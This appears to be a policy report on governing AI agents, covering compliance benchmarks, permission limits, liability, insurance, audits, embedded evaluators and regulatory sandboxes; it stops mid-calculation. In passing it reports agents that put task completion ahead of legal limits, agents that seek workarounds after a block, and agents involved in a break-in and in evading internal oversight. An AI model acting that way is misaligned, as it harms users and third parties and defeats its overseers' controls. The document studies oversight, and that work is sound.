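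Existing benchmarks suggest that agents don't reliably follow the law even when nobody asks them to break it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless requests in six areas of EU law and checks whether the resulting tool calls are legal. Including the relevant regulation in the prompt helped but didn't ensure compliance. The benchmark doesn't cover tasks with several steps, so it would miss an agent that reads a passport file and then emails a stranger. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested agents on US copyright law and found that they tended to prioritize finishing the task over staying within legal limits.

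### Turning the law into checks

To enforce a law in software, a developer has to turn it into something a program can check. This is easy for a rule about certified suppliers, which needs only a price and a list of certificates. It is much harder for a duty to take "reasonable care", because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances and sometimes on what a judge decides years later.

Developers can replace the legal standard with a simpler rule, such as blocking any email that contains a passport number. But this rule would stop the agent from sending the number to a hotel that legally needs it, and would let through an email about the traveller's medical condition. Such a rule will always block some legal actions and allow some illegal ones, so a test has to count both kinds of error.

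Another option is to have a language model judge whether an action is legal. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) offers a way to check such judges, at least for laws about AI. It compares language models' compliance scores with the median score from human assessors. Its statistics include a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point one, and a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the model and the assessors order the cases.

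A model judge can have a perfect rank correlation with human scores and still be unsafe to use. If it always scores cases one point too leniently, it ranks them in the right order but would approve every case that falls just short of the standard. The benchmark therefore also reports the average difference between the model's scores and the human scores. A developer that wants to block actions automatically should check this difference first.

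### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profiles

Companies also need somewhere to record which rules apply to which agent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for each use of an agent. The profile has seven sections:

- the agent's identity and scope
- the setting in which it works
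- what it may do
- how the company enforces those limits
- the evidence required before release
- monitoring and incidents
- sign-offs and dates for review

The most useful part classifies actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited, and requires a technical control for every limit. A profile for the travel agent might include these entries.

| Action | Status | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
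| Search for fares | Permitted | Read-only access to airline websites |
| Pay for a trip | Conditional on the traveller's consent | A card with a $900 limit that stays locked until she approves |
| Email passport details to an unknown address | Prohibited | A filter on the company's mail server |
| Pass the hotel search to another agent | Permitted, without the card | A separate login that can't make payments |

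The last row follows from the playbook's sensible rule that an agent taking over part of a task gets only the permissions that both it and the agent handing over the work already have. As noted earlier, two of the main software kits for building agents leave the deployer to set this up.

The playbook also says that no critical limit should depend solely on another AI system. An agent gets more authority only after it meets set standards of evidence and the company approves the change. Spending caps can cover the cost of running the agent as well as what it buys, since an agent stuck in a loop can use up a lot of computing time.

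The profile is a proposal. The World Economic Forum based it on workshops, meetings and interviews, and calls it an early contribution that will need revision. The playbook says the framework is intended to speed up deployment and reduce risk, but it doesn't compare companies that use the profile with companies that don't. A large company could test this by introducing profiles for a random half of its new agents six months before the rest, then comparing violations, delays and staff time between the two groups. Profiles might help mainly because writing one makes someone notice that a limit has no control enforcing it.

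### A trial of instructions, limits and both

A bench test could answer many of the questions these studies leave open. Researchers would run the same AI travel agent on test websites under four conditions: no added rules, written instructions only, enforced limits only, and both. The instructions and limits would cover the same rules, such as a budget, a list of approved hotels and a ban on sending passport details to strangers.

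The researchers would write 600 different tasks and run each one once in every group, which makes 2,400 runs per model:

- 200 ordinary tasks, in which the agent has no reason to break a rule
- 200 tempting tasks, in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to finish
- 200 look-alike tasks, in which the right action resembles a violation, such as sending a passport scan to a consulate for a visa

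Half of the tempting tasks should include an urgent deadline, because deadlines affected the purchasing assistants so badly. The instructions should state each rule as a clear command, so that nobody can blame a violation on vague wording.

| Outcome | How the researchers would measure it |
|---|---|
| Attempted violations | Actions that would break a rule, counted before any limit stops them |
| Completed violations | Those that take effect on the test websites, including workarounds after a block |
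| Wrongly blocked actions | Share of permitted actions that the limits stop |
| Completed work | Share of tasks that the agent finishes without breaking a rule |

Counting attempts separately from completed violations would show whether the instructions still matter once limits are in place. Suppose the agent tries to break a rule on 40% of tempting tasks without instructions and 10% with them, and the limits stop 90% of attempts. Instructions alone would leave violations on 10% of these tasks, limits alone on 4%, and both on 1%. The agent would also be blocked on 36% of the tasks with limits alone, compared with 9% with both, so the instructions could prevent a lot of wasted work. But the two measures may miss the same violations. If neither covers passport numbers that the agent types into a hotel's comment box, using both won't prevent that disclosure.

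With 200 tempting tasks per group, the researchers could detect a fall in completed violations from 20% to 10%. The look-alike tasks would be enough to detect a rise in wrongly blocked tasks from about 2% to 8%, and the ordinary tasks would be enough to detect a fall in completed work from 90% to 80%. Detecting smaller differences, which a bank would probably care about, would take more tasks. The researchers should also repeat the test on several models, because the studies of written rules found large differences between models.

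A deployer could then run a cheap pilot on real bookings, with the limits logging their decisions without blocking anything. Staff would review a random sample of the actions the limits would have stopped and a sample of those they would have allowed. For a system like Kyvvu's, this review would also provide the missing calibration data. If staff reviewed 200 actions with scores near 0.7, they could estimate the share of such actions that are violations to within about six percentage points.

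A pilot that doesn't block anything can't show what an agent does after being blocked. The deployer would have to turn the limits on for a random half of its users to find out whether agents give up, ask for help or look for another way to do the same thing.

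## Liability, insurance and outside audits

Liability, insurance and audits influence the companies behind an AI agent, while written rules and permission limits constrain the agent itself. Liability makes a company pay for harm it caused, which gives it a reason to prevent more. Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a regular premium, and the insurer can charge careless customers more or require precautions. An audit reveals what a company wouldn't volunteer about its safety practices, so that regulators, customers or its directors can act.

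Liability works only if someone can prove who caused the harm. Insurers need usable data on past losses, and auditors need access to the evidence and no reason to hide what it shows.

A single mistaken booking can test all three conditions. A developer builds a travel agent, a corporate travel agency configures it, and a traveller tells it to book "the Lisbon conference trip". The agent buys a $900 non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. The developer had released an update the night before, the agency had turned off approval for purchases under $1,000, and the traveller never gave a date.

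### Who pays for the wrong ticket

Each party can blame the other two. A good activity log might show that the agent misread the traveller's calendar, but it wouldn't settle how much the agency is to blame for switching off the approval gate.

A company that cares only about its own costs will take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < harm prevented × share of that harm the company expects to pay for

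Suppose a better date check would cost the developer $40,000 a year and prevent 100 wrong bookings that would have caused $90,000 in losses. A developer that expects to pay for all of those losses will build the check. If courts split each loss equally between the three parties, the check saves the developer only $30,000, so it won't build it. Few people will sue over a $900 ticket, and if only one traveller in ten makes a claim, even a fully liable developer saves only $9,000.

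Large losses are more likely to reach a court, but the company may be unable to pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets has little financial reason to care whether its agent does $2 million or $50 million of damage.

A simple remedy is to make the deployer pay the customer, then let the deployer recover the money from the developer under their contract. A Canadian tribunal took the first step in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, and awarded the customer about C$812. But the tribunal didn't have to divide the blame between a deployer and a developer.

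Two newer laws deal with proof. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company was at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as money spent on the wrong ticket.

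No published study appears to show that any of these rules has made agent developers more careful. A developer that sells its agent to 400 travel agencies could test part of the theory by contracting to refund a random half of the agencies for wrong bookings. If the agencies that get refunds are quicker to switch off approval gates, who pays for mistakes affects how much care deployers take. With 200 agencies in each group, the developer could detect a fall in the share that keep the gates on from 70% to about 56%. The trial couldn't show how liability affects the developer's own care, because every agency gets the same product.

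### What insurers will cover

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often customers will claim and how much each claim will cost, then adds a margin. Estimating a claim rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes about 96 claims, which is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)². If one in 200 deployers files a claim each year, the insurer needs more than 19,000 customer-years of data. By the time a new insurer had collected that much data, the agents would probably be running on different models.

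No insurer appears to have published claims data for AI agents. The AI Agent Index lists known incidents for some products but not how many tasks those products completed safely, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from it.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for certain other policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

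The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began selling policies at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI systems that underperform. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers insurance for AI agents and ties the cover to a safety standard it helped create. Its approach is the closest to the theory that insurers will require precautions, but there is no public evidence that customers who meet the standard lose less money.

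Insurers also have to worry about many customers claiming at once. An insurer covering 10,000 deployers would expect 50 claims a year at the rate above. Most agent products run on one of three model families, so a faulty model update could plausibly affect half of those deployers. The resulting 5,000 claims would be as many as the insurer would normally expect in 100 years.

An insurer could test a precaution by requiring it from a random half of its new customers. If there were one claim per 200 customers a year, the insurer would need about 9,400 customers in each group to detect that the precaution halved claims. Insurers would have to pool their results, or count small mistakes that never lead to a claim.

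### The audit laws in Illinois and California

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits from January 2028. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above the computing threshold in California's incident-reporting law.

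The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer could pass the audit by following weak rules. The framework does have to address models that get around oversight inside the company, which is relevant to OpenAI's July incident. But a ticket for the wrong week is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and the audit requirement doesn't apply to the travel agency or to a small firm that builds agents on someone else's model.

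The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, although the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and the Act includes no routine check of the auditor's work. The developer must publish a redacted report and send the state a redacted copy. The summary by another law firm, Cooley (2026), doesn't mention that the state's copy is redacted. The fine for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

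The Act gives injured people no new right to sue. However, Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits, so an audit could supply some of the proof needed to establish liability. For the same reason, developers may press auditors to word their findings vaguely.

California passed two audit laws in September 2026, and neither requires developers to be audited. The first (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". If someone sues a developer for harm, an audit done to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives developers some reason to buy one.

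The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bans unregistered auditors from doing audits the law covers. The legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that lawmakers weakened it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

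### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI safety accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its clauses. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

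The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the minimum standards exist.

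Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, an evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. That seems right, since most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. However, Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself.

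Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving such access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged messages or, by default, model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly to any redactions it thinks go too far.

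Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic, which pays it directly for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter.

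OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even METR's earlier investigation of OpenAI wasn't financially separate from the company. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article from California senator Jerry McNerney's office, notes that OpenAI provided the $400,000 in computing credits for free, and that METR used a model from the same family as those in the attack.

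An evaluator at the developer might discover that last night's update broke how the travel agent handles dates. But it probably wouldn't see the agency's settings, so it couldn't tell whether an approval gate would have caught the mistake.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required many of them to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new scheme that differed from the old one in four ways:

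- The organisers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new scheme were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

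Factories in the new scheme also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Few studies of auditing measure the harm itself, and this one shows that honest audits can reduce it, at least where a regulator can punish firms that fail. Because the scheme changed several things at once, the experiment can't establish how much each contributed.

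AI audits have the same incentive problem. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat did under the old scheme, and the California laws and the White House accord don't prevent this. Bans on success fees and financial interests help, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. This pressure could be worse in AI, because losing a client matters more to an auditor with only six possible clients.

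Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy.

| | Gujarat factories | Large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number available for a trial | 473 | A handful |
| What the auditor judges | A measurement against a numerical limit | Whether the company "substantially complied" with its own framework |
| How to check the auditor | Another engineer repeats the measurement | Another team needs the same confidential access, perhaps for weeks |
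| What shows less harm | Less pollution | Fewer rare incidents, many of them undetected |

### The trouble with comparing before and after

Suppose the Illinois law covers six developers and researchers count serious safety failures at each one before and after 2028. If failures fall at five of the six, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. If they fall at all six, the probability drops to about 3%, but the researchers still couldn't attribute the decline to the law, because the same companies are also replacing their models, responding to other laws and reacting to the incidents of 2026.

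Developers release the same models everywhere, so comparing Illinois with other states wouldn't help. The companies that signed the accord have agreed to hire auditors before 2027 begins, so that year won't provide a baseline without audits either.

### Testing the auditors

Testing audit quality is more practical because even six developers can provide plenty of data if researchers count individual findings instead of companies.

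In a duplicate blind audit, two teams examine the same developer without seeing each other's results. If they disagree about whether it complied, at least one is wrong. Their findings also give a rough estimate of what both missed, by a method that biologists use to count animals:

total defects ≈ (defects the first team finds × defects the second team finds) ÷ defects both find

If one team finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss the defects that the developer has hidden best.

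Planting defects in a developer's records can test how many its auditors find and report. A few trusted people at the developer would alter copies of the records, for example by deleting a required approval or adding a week when a monitoring tool was off, while the real safeguards kept running. If auditors report 20 of 30 such defects, their true detection rate is probably between 47% and 83%. The developer's managers mustn't know which defects are fake, because if they did, they would have no reason to press the auditor to leave them out. The developer should also get the state attorney general's agreement to the test, because the Illinois Act bans materially false statements about compliance.

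Assigning auditors at random would test the main lesson from Gujarat. But a trial that assigned auditors to three developers and let the other three choose their own would be too small. There are only 20 ways to divide six companies into two groups of three, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance 5% of the time if assigning auditors had no effect.

Researchers could instead divide each audit into ten parts, one for each topic that the Illinois Act requires a framework to cover, such as cybersecurity, incident response and internal use of models. Six developers would provide 60 parts. A lottery would assign 30 to auditors drawn from a qualified pool and paid from a common fund, and the other 30 to auditors chosen and paid by the developers. With two defects planted in each part, the trial would be large enough to detect a rise from 50% to 75% in the share of planted defects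 that auditors report, provided that defects at the same company are roughly independent.

The accord's signatories could start drawing auditors by lot in 2027 without a new law, since nothing in the accord's published clauses prevents it. Six months after each audit, another team should check how many of the real defects the developer has fixed and try to trigger the failures those fixes were meant to prevent.

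## Regulatory sandboxes and whether to pilot before legislating

A regulator can try a measure, such as randomly assigned auditors, on a few companies before a legislature makes it compulsory. A regulatory sandbox seems the obvious place for this, although most sandboxes have tested companies' products rather than the regulator's rules.

Suppose the developer of an AI travel agent wants it to spend up to $900 without asking the user each time, but a payments rule requires consent for every purchase. A sandbox would typically work like this:

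1. The developer applies to the regulator, describes the product and its risks, and names the rule that stands in its way. The regulator accepts or rejects the application.
2. The regulator agrees not to enforce that rule against the developer for a year. In some sandboxes, it only clarifies how the existing rules apply.
3. The two sides agree on safeguards, such as a limit of 500 customers, refunds for wrong bookings and a right for the regulator to end the test at any time.
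4. The developer sends the regulator regular data on bookings, errors and complaints.
5. At the end, the developer gets permission to continue, changes the product or withdraws it.
6. The regulator publishes what it learned, so that legislators and other companies can use it.

Technical sandboxes, which contain an agent's mistakes, involve no regulator and no change in the rules. A company can use a technical sandbox without a regulatory one, and vice versa.

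A regulatory sandbox can test an agent, a governance measure or a rule, and each needs a different comparison.

| What the sandbox tests | Question about the travel agent | Comparison that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Does it buy the wrong ticket more often than a person would? | The agent and human travel agents on similar trips |
| A governance measure | Does a $900 card limit reduce losses? | The same agent with and without the limit |
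| A rule | Should the law require consent for every purchase? | Companies that have to follow the rule and companies that don't |

### AI prescription renewals in Utah

The most detailed public record of a sandbox for an AI agent comes from Utah. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to waive specified rules for a limited time. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions.

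The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how an AI handles prescription renewals. The patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI checks a prescription database, then either authorises a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new prescription, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

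The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice and telehealth against Doctronic. Patients keep their right to sue, and privacy law and all federal law still apply. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Doctors review less of the AI's work as the pilot progresses. Utah used the same approach for Nolla Health, whose app has prescribed acne creams and gels since October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the size of each phase, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives the conditions for moving to the next phase.

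| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |
| Condition for less oversight | Benchmarks with no published pass marks | 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed "hard stops" |

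Nolla's conditions are better than Doctronic's because they leave less room to dispute whether the company has met them. But 100 patients are too few to test the hard stops, which are cases in which the app must not prescribe. If ten of the 100 patients have a hard stop and the app catches all ten, it could still be missing as many as 26% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports five months of early results from Doctronic. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

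Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. But because the second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, this step could only raise the agreement rate. A second review of some approved renewals might have found mistakes the first doctor missed.

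The reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review. Doctors who know what the AI recommended may also agree with it too readily, as the studies of approval gates suggest. The state could check this by adding a few fictional patients with dangerous drug combinations.

The results also come from a small group, since the pilot was still in the phase that covers the first 250 patients. Even if none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%. That rate would apply with a doctor checking every renewal, so it wouldn't show how safe the AI is once doctors check only one in ten.

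In its own update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most benefits were to be measured in later phases. One obvious benefit to measure is whether patients go fewer days without their medicine than similar patients who renew in the usual way.

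Even good results could soon be out of date. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but a retuned system would differ from the one the doctors reviewed. The company could at least run the new version on the old cases and have doctors examine every decision that changes. Fierce Healthcare also reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires them to check every case. If the state has relaxed this safeguard, it should publish the reason.

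### Who gets to question the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused a day later because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), describes each agreement as "a controlled test to assess safety and governance practices".

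So far, the Doctronic pilot has mostly tested the agent. Every patient in a given phase gets the same oversight, so the state can't separate the effect of less oversight from the effects of new patients or a newer version of the AI. It could isolate the effect of oversight by randomly assigning some second-phase renewals to review before they go out and others to review afterwards.

The state considered one possible rule, requiring Doctronic to have access to patients' existing health records. In a desk analysis, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of such access against the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. Requiring access for a random half of patients would have shown how often the records change the renewal decision.

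Later pilots improved on the first. Nolla met the board before launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees its prescription reviews. Two large health systems have agreed to test AI tools and report their findings, and the state plans to use third-party evaluators, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the phased design itself, not just to how pilots are evaluated, because human review becomes occasional.

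### Live testing at the UK's financial regulator

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helps firms test AI on real customers without waiving any rules. Firms in its AI Live Testing scheme get guidance from the regulator and from Advai, an AI testing company. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms and promised to publish an evaluation.

The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander and tested uses such as financial advice, debt resolution and complaints handling, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. The second group started in April 2026. Its eight firms include Barclays, Lloyds, UBS and GoCardless (Retail Banker International, 2026). Their tests include "agentic payments", in which an AI agent pays on a customer's behalf.

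No numerical results are available yet. The FCA (2026) expects testing to finish by the end of 2026 and plans to publish the evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

The regulator has already published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice, which draw partly on these tests. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes one firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, the firm tested it with a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Other firms set up governance only after deploying their AI tools, so staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged.

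Other firms can learn from these examples, but the examples have the same weakness as the case studies Singapore invited, except that the regulator chose these.

The FCA could learn more from its payment tests. It plans a framework for agents in finance that will cover identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). If a firm in the tests limited agent spending for a randomly chosen half of its customers, the FCA would have some evidence about delegated authority before it settled the framework. Because each group has only five to ten firms, randomising customers would work better than randomising firms.

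### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore's scheme mainly evaluates methods for testing AI. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The published lessons are practical, such as testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and using language models as graders only with care.

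A permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox followed in July 2025 and also accepts agents. It helps companies check for problems such as data leaks and hidden hostile instructions. Companies don't need a legal waiver to take part, because Singapore has no general AI law.

Singapore also helped lead a 2025 exercise in which AI safety institutes from several countries ran bench tests of how agents handle sensitive information and fraud in different languages. The exercise evaluated the testing methods as well as the agents. Neither scheme appears to have published a comparison of harm with and without a governance measure.

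The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027. The deadline was 2 August 2026 until an amending law that took effect in July 2026 extended it. A company in a sandbox agrees on a plan with the national authority and later gets an exit report. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it still has to pay for any damage it causes to others.

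Under the Act, an exit report can become public only if both the company and the authority agree, so companies can keep embarrassing results private. National authorities must publish annual reports, which would be much more useful if they listed every company that entered a sandbox, the outcomes it measured and the reason it left.

Spain started early and selected 12 high-risk AI systems for a trial sandbox in 2025. It used the trial to write guidance on complying with the Act, so its sandbox comes closer than the others to testing the rules. But learning to comply with a rule doesn't show that the rule prevents harm, and Spain appears to have published no figures on whether these rules do.

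### What studies of financial sandboxes measured

Financial sandboxes have existed for longer, and researchers have had time to study the FCA's original sandbox, which opened in 2016. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, compared firms that had entered the sandbox with similar firms that hadn't. Entering increased the capital a firm raised over the next two years by about 15% and its chance of raising any capital by about 50%.

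Investors may have trusted these firms more because a regulator had looked at them, or because the firms now understood the rules better. We can't tell from either reason whether their customers were better off. A lender that overcharges vulnerable borrowers might also find it easier to raise money after taking part in a sandbox.

The FCA's own *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) found that about 90% of firms that completed tests in the first group continued towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after their tests. The FCA required safeguards for customers but didn't compare their losses with those of people who used similar products outside the sandbox.

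Funding is easy to count because companies announce it and databases record it. Harm to customers takes longer to appear, and the firm that caused it may be the only one that knows. A sandbox for AI agents should therefore require firms to keep reporting errors and complaints for some time after the test, even if they have withdrawn the product.

### The argument for piloting first

*Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, a September 2025 research agenda from Partnership on AI, recommends that policymakers gather evidence, including through sandboxes, "rather than advancing prescriptive regulations". Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. The agenda contains 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones, some of them on how to evaluate possible policies.

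The argument for piloting first is that nobody yet knows how people will use agents or what effects agents will have, so rules written now may be wrong, and pilots would produce evidence for better ones. This justifies delay only if waiting would do less harm than a mistaken rule. The agenda still asks governments to start preparing immediately.

Uncertainty about the effects of governance measures supports caution about both acting and waiting. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this problem an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

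Some of the uncertainty also comes from the absence of rules. AI developers hold much of the evidence about their own agents, and without a duty to report incidents they can keep it private. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments that demand strong evidence before they regulate will neglect risks that are hard to study. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

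Supporters of piloting can fairly reply that the evidence on AI agents is different from the evidence on tobacco. By the 1960s, there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and calls for more research were mostly an excuse for delay. There is no comparable evidence that, say, approval gates reduce harm, and the findings on inattentive reviewers suggest that a law requiring approval for every action could backfire. The tobacco example is therefore a better argument for setting a deadline for a pilot than for skipping it.

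Some rules do more damage than others if they turn out to be wrong. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study risks, for example through documentation and incident reporting. A badly designed reporting duty would waste some of companies' staff time, but the government would still learn something. A mistaken ban on agents that make payments without consent would do far more damage, and it would prevent anyone from collecting data on such agents.

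*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) similarly argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster, for example by protecting outside researchers who test AI systems and by monitoring harm after release. On this view, some legislation should come before the pilots because it would supply the pilots' data.

### Do pilots produce usable evidence?

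Evidence is currently the weakest part of the argument. Utah has agreement rates from a small group of patients, the FCA has case studies, and Singapore has lessons about testing, but legislators cannot use any of these to determine how much harm a given measure prevents.

Better designs could fix part of the problem, but some limits of sandboxes are harder to remove. Companies volunteer, so careless ones stay away. A firm that knows its regulator is watching will probably take more care than it would later. And most sandboxes relax a rule for a few firms, which gives little information about what would happen if the government imposed a new rule on everyone.

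A sandbox that admits one product at a time would also miss harm that arises when agents from different companies interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* recommends sandboxes that test these interactions. A regulator could ask an airline, a bank and two competing agent developers to enter together, though it would have to persuade the competitors to share data.

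Partnership on AI has since called for controlled environments in which policymakers can test governance approaches before scaling them up. These would be closer to what legislators need than the sandboxes described so far, if whoever runs them measures harm and includes a comparison group.

### Does waiting cost less than a mistake?

The 2025 agenda assumed there was still time to prepare, noting that reliability and security problems were holding back the adoption of agents. A year later, the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed UK financial firms, and 80% of the 105 that answered in full had deployed agents, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Most of these agents only supported decisions that people made and carried out, and the respondents may not be typical. Even so, delay no longer seems as harmless as it did in 2025.

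A hypothetical example shows how the cost of delay affects whether to pilot a rule before legislating. Suppose that over three years a rule would cost companies $10 million and, if it works, avert $30 million of harm, with both amounts spread evenly over the period. If it doesn't work, it averts nothing. A one-year pilot would cost $1 million and show for certain whether the rule works, but the rule wouldn't be in force during that year.

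Let p be the chance that the rule works. In millions of dollars, the expected benefits are:

legislate at once = 30p − 10

pilot first = p × (20 − 6.67) − 1 = 13.33p − 1

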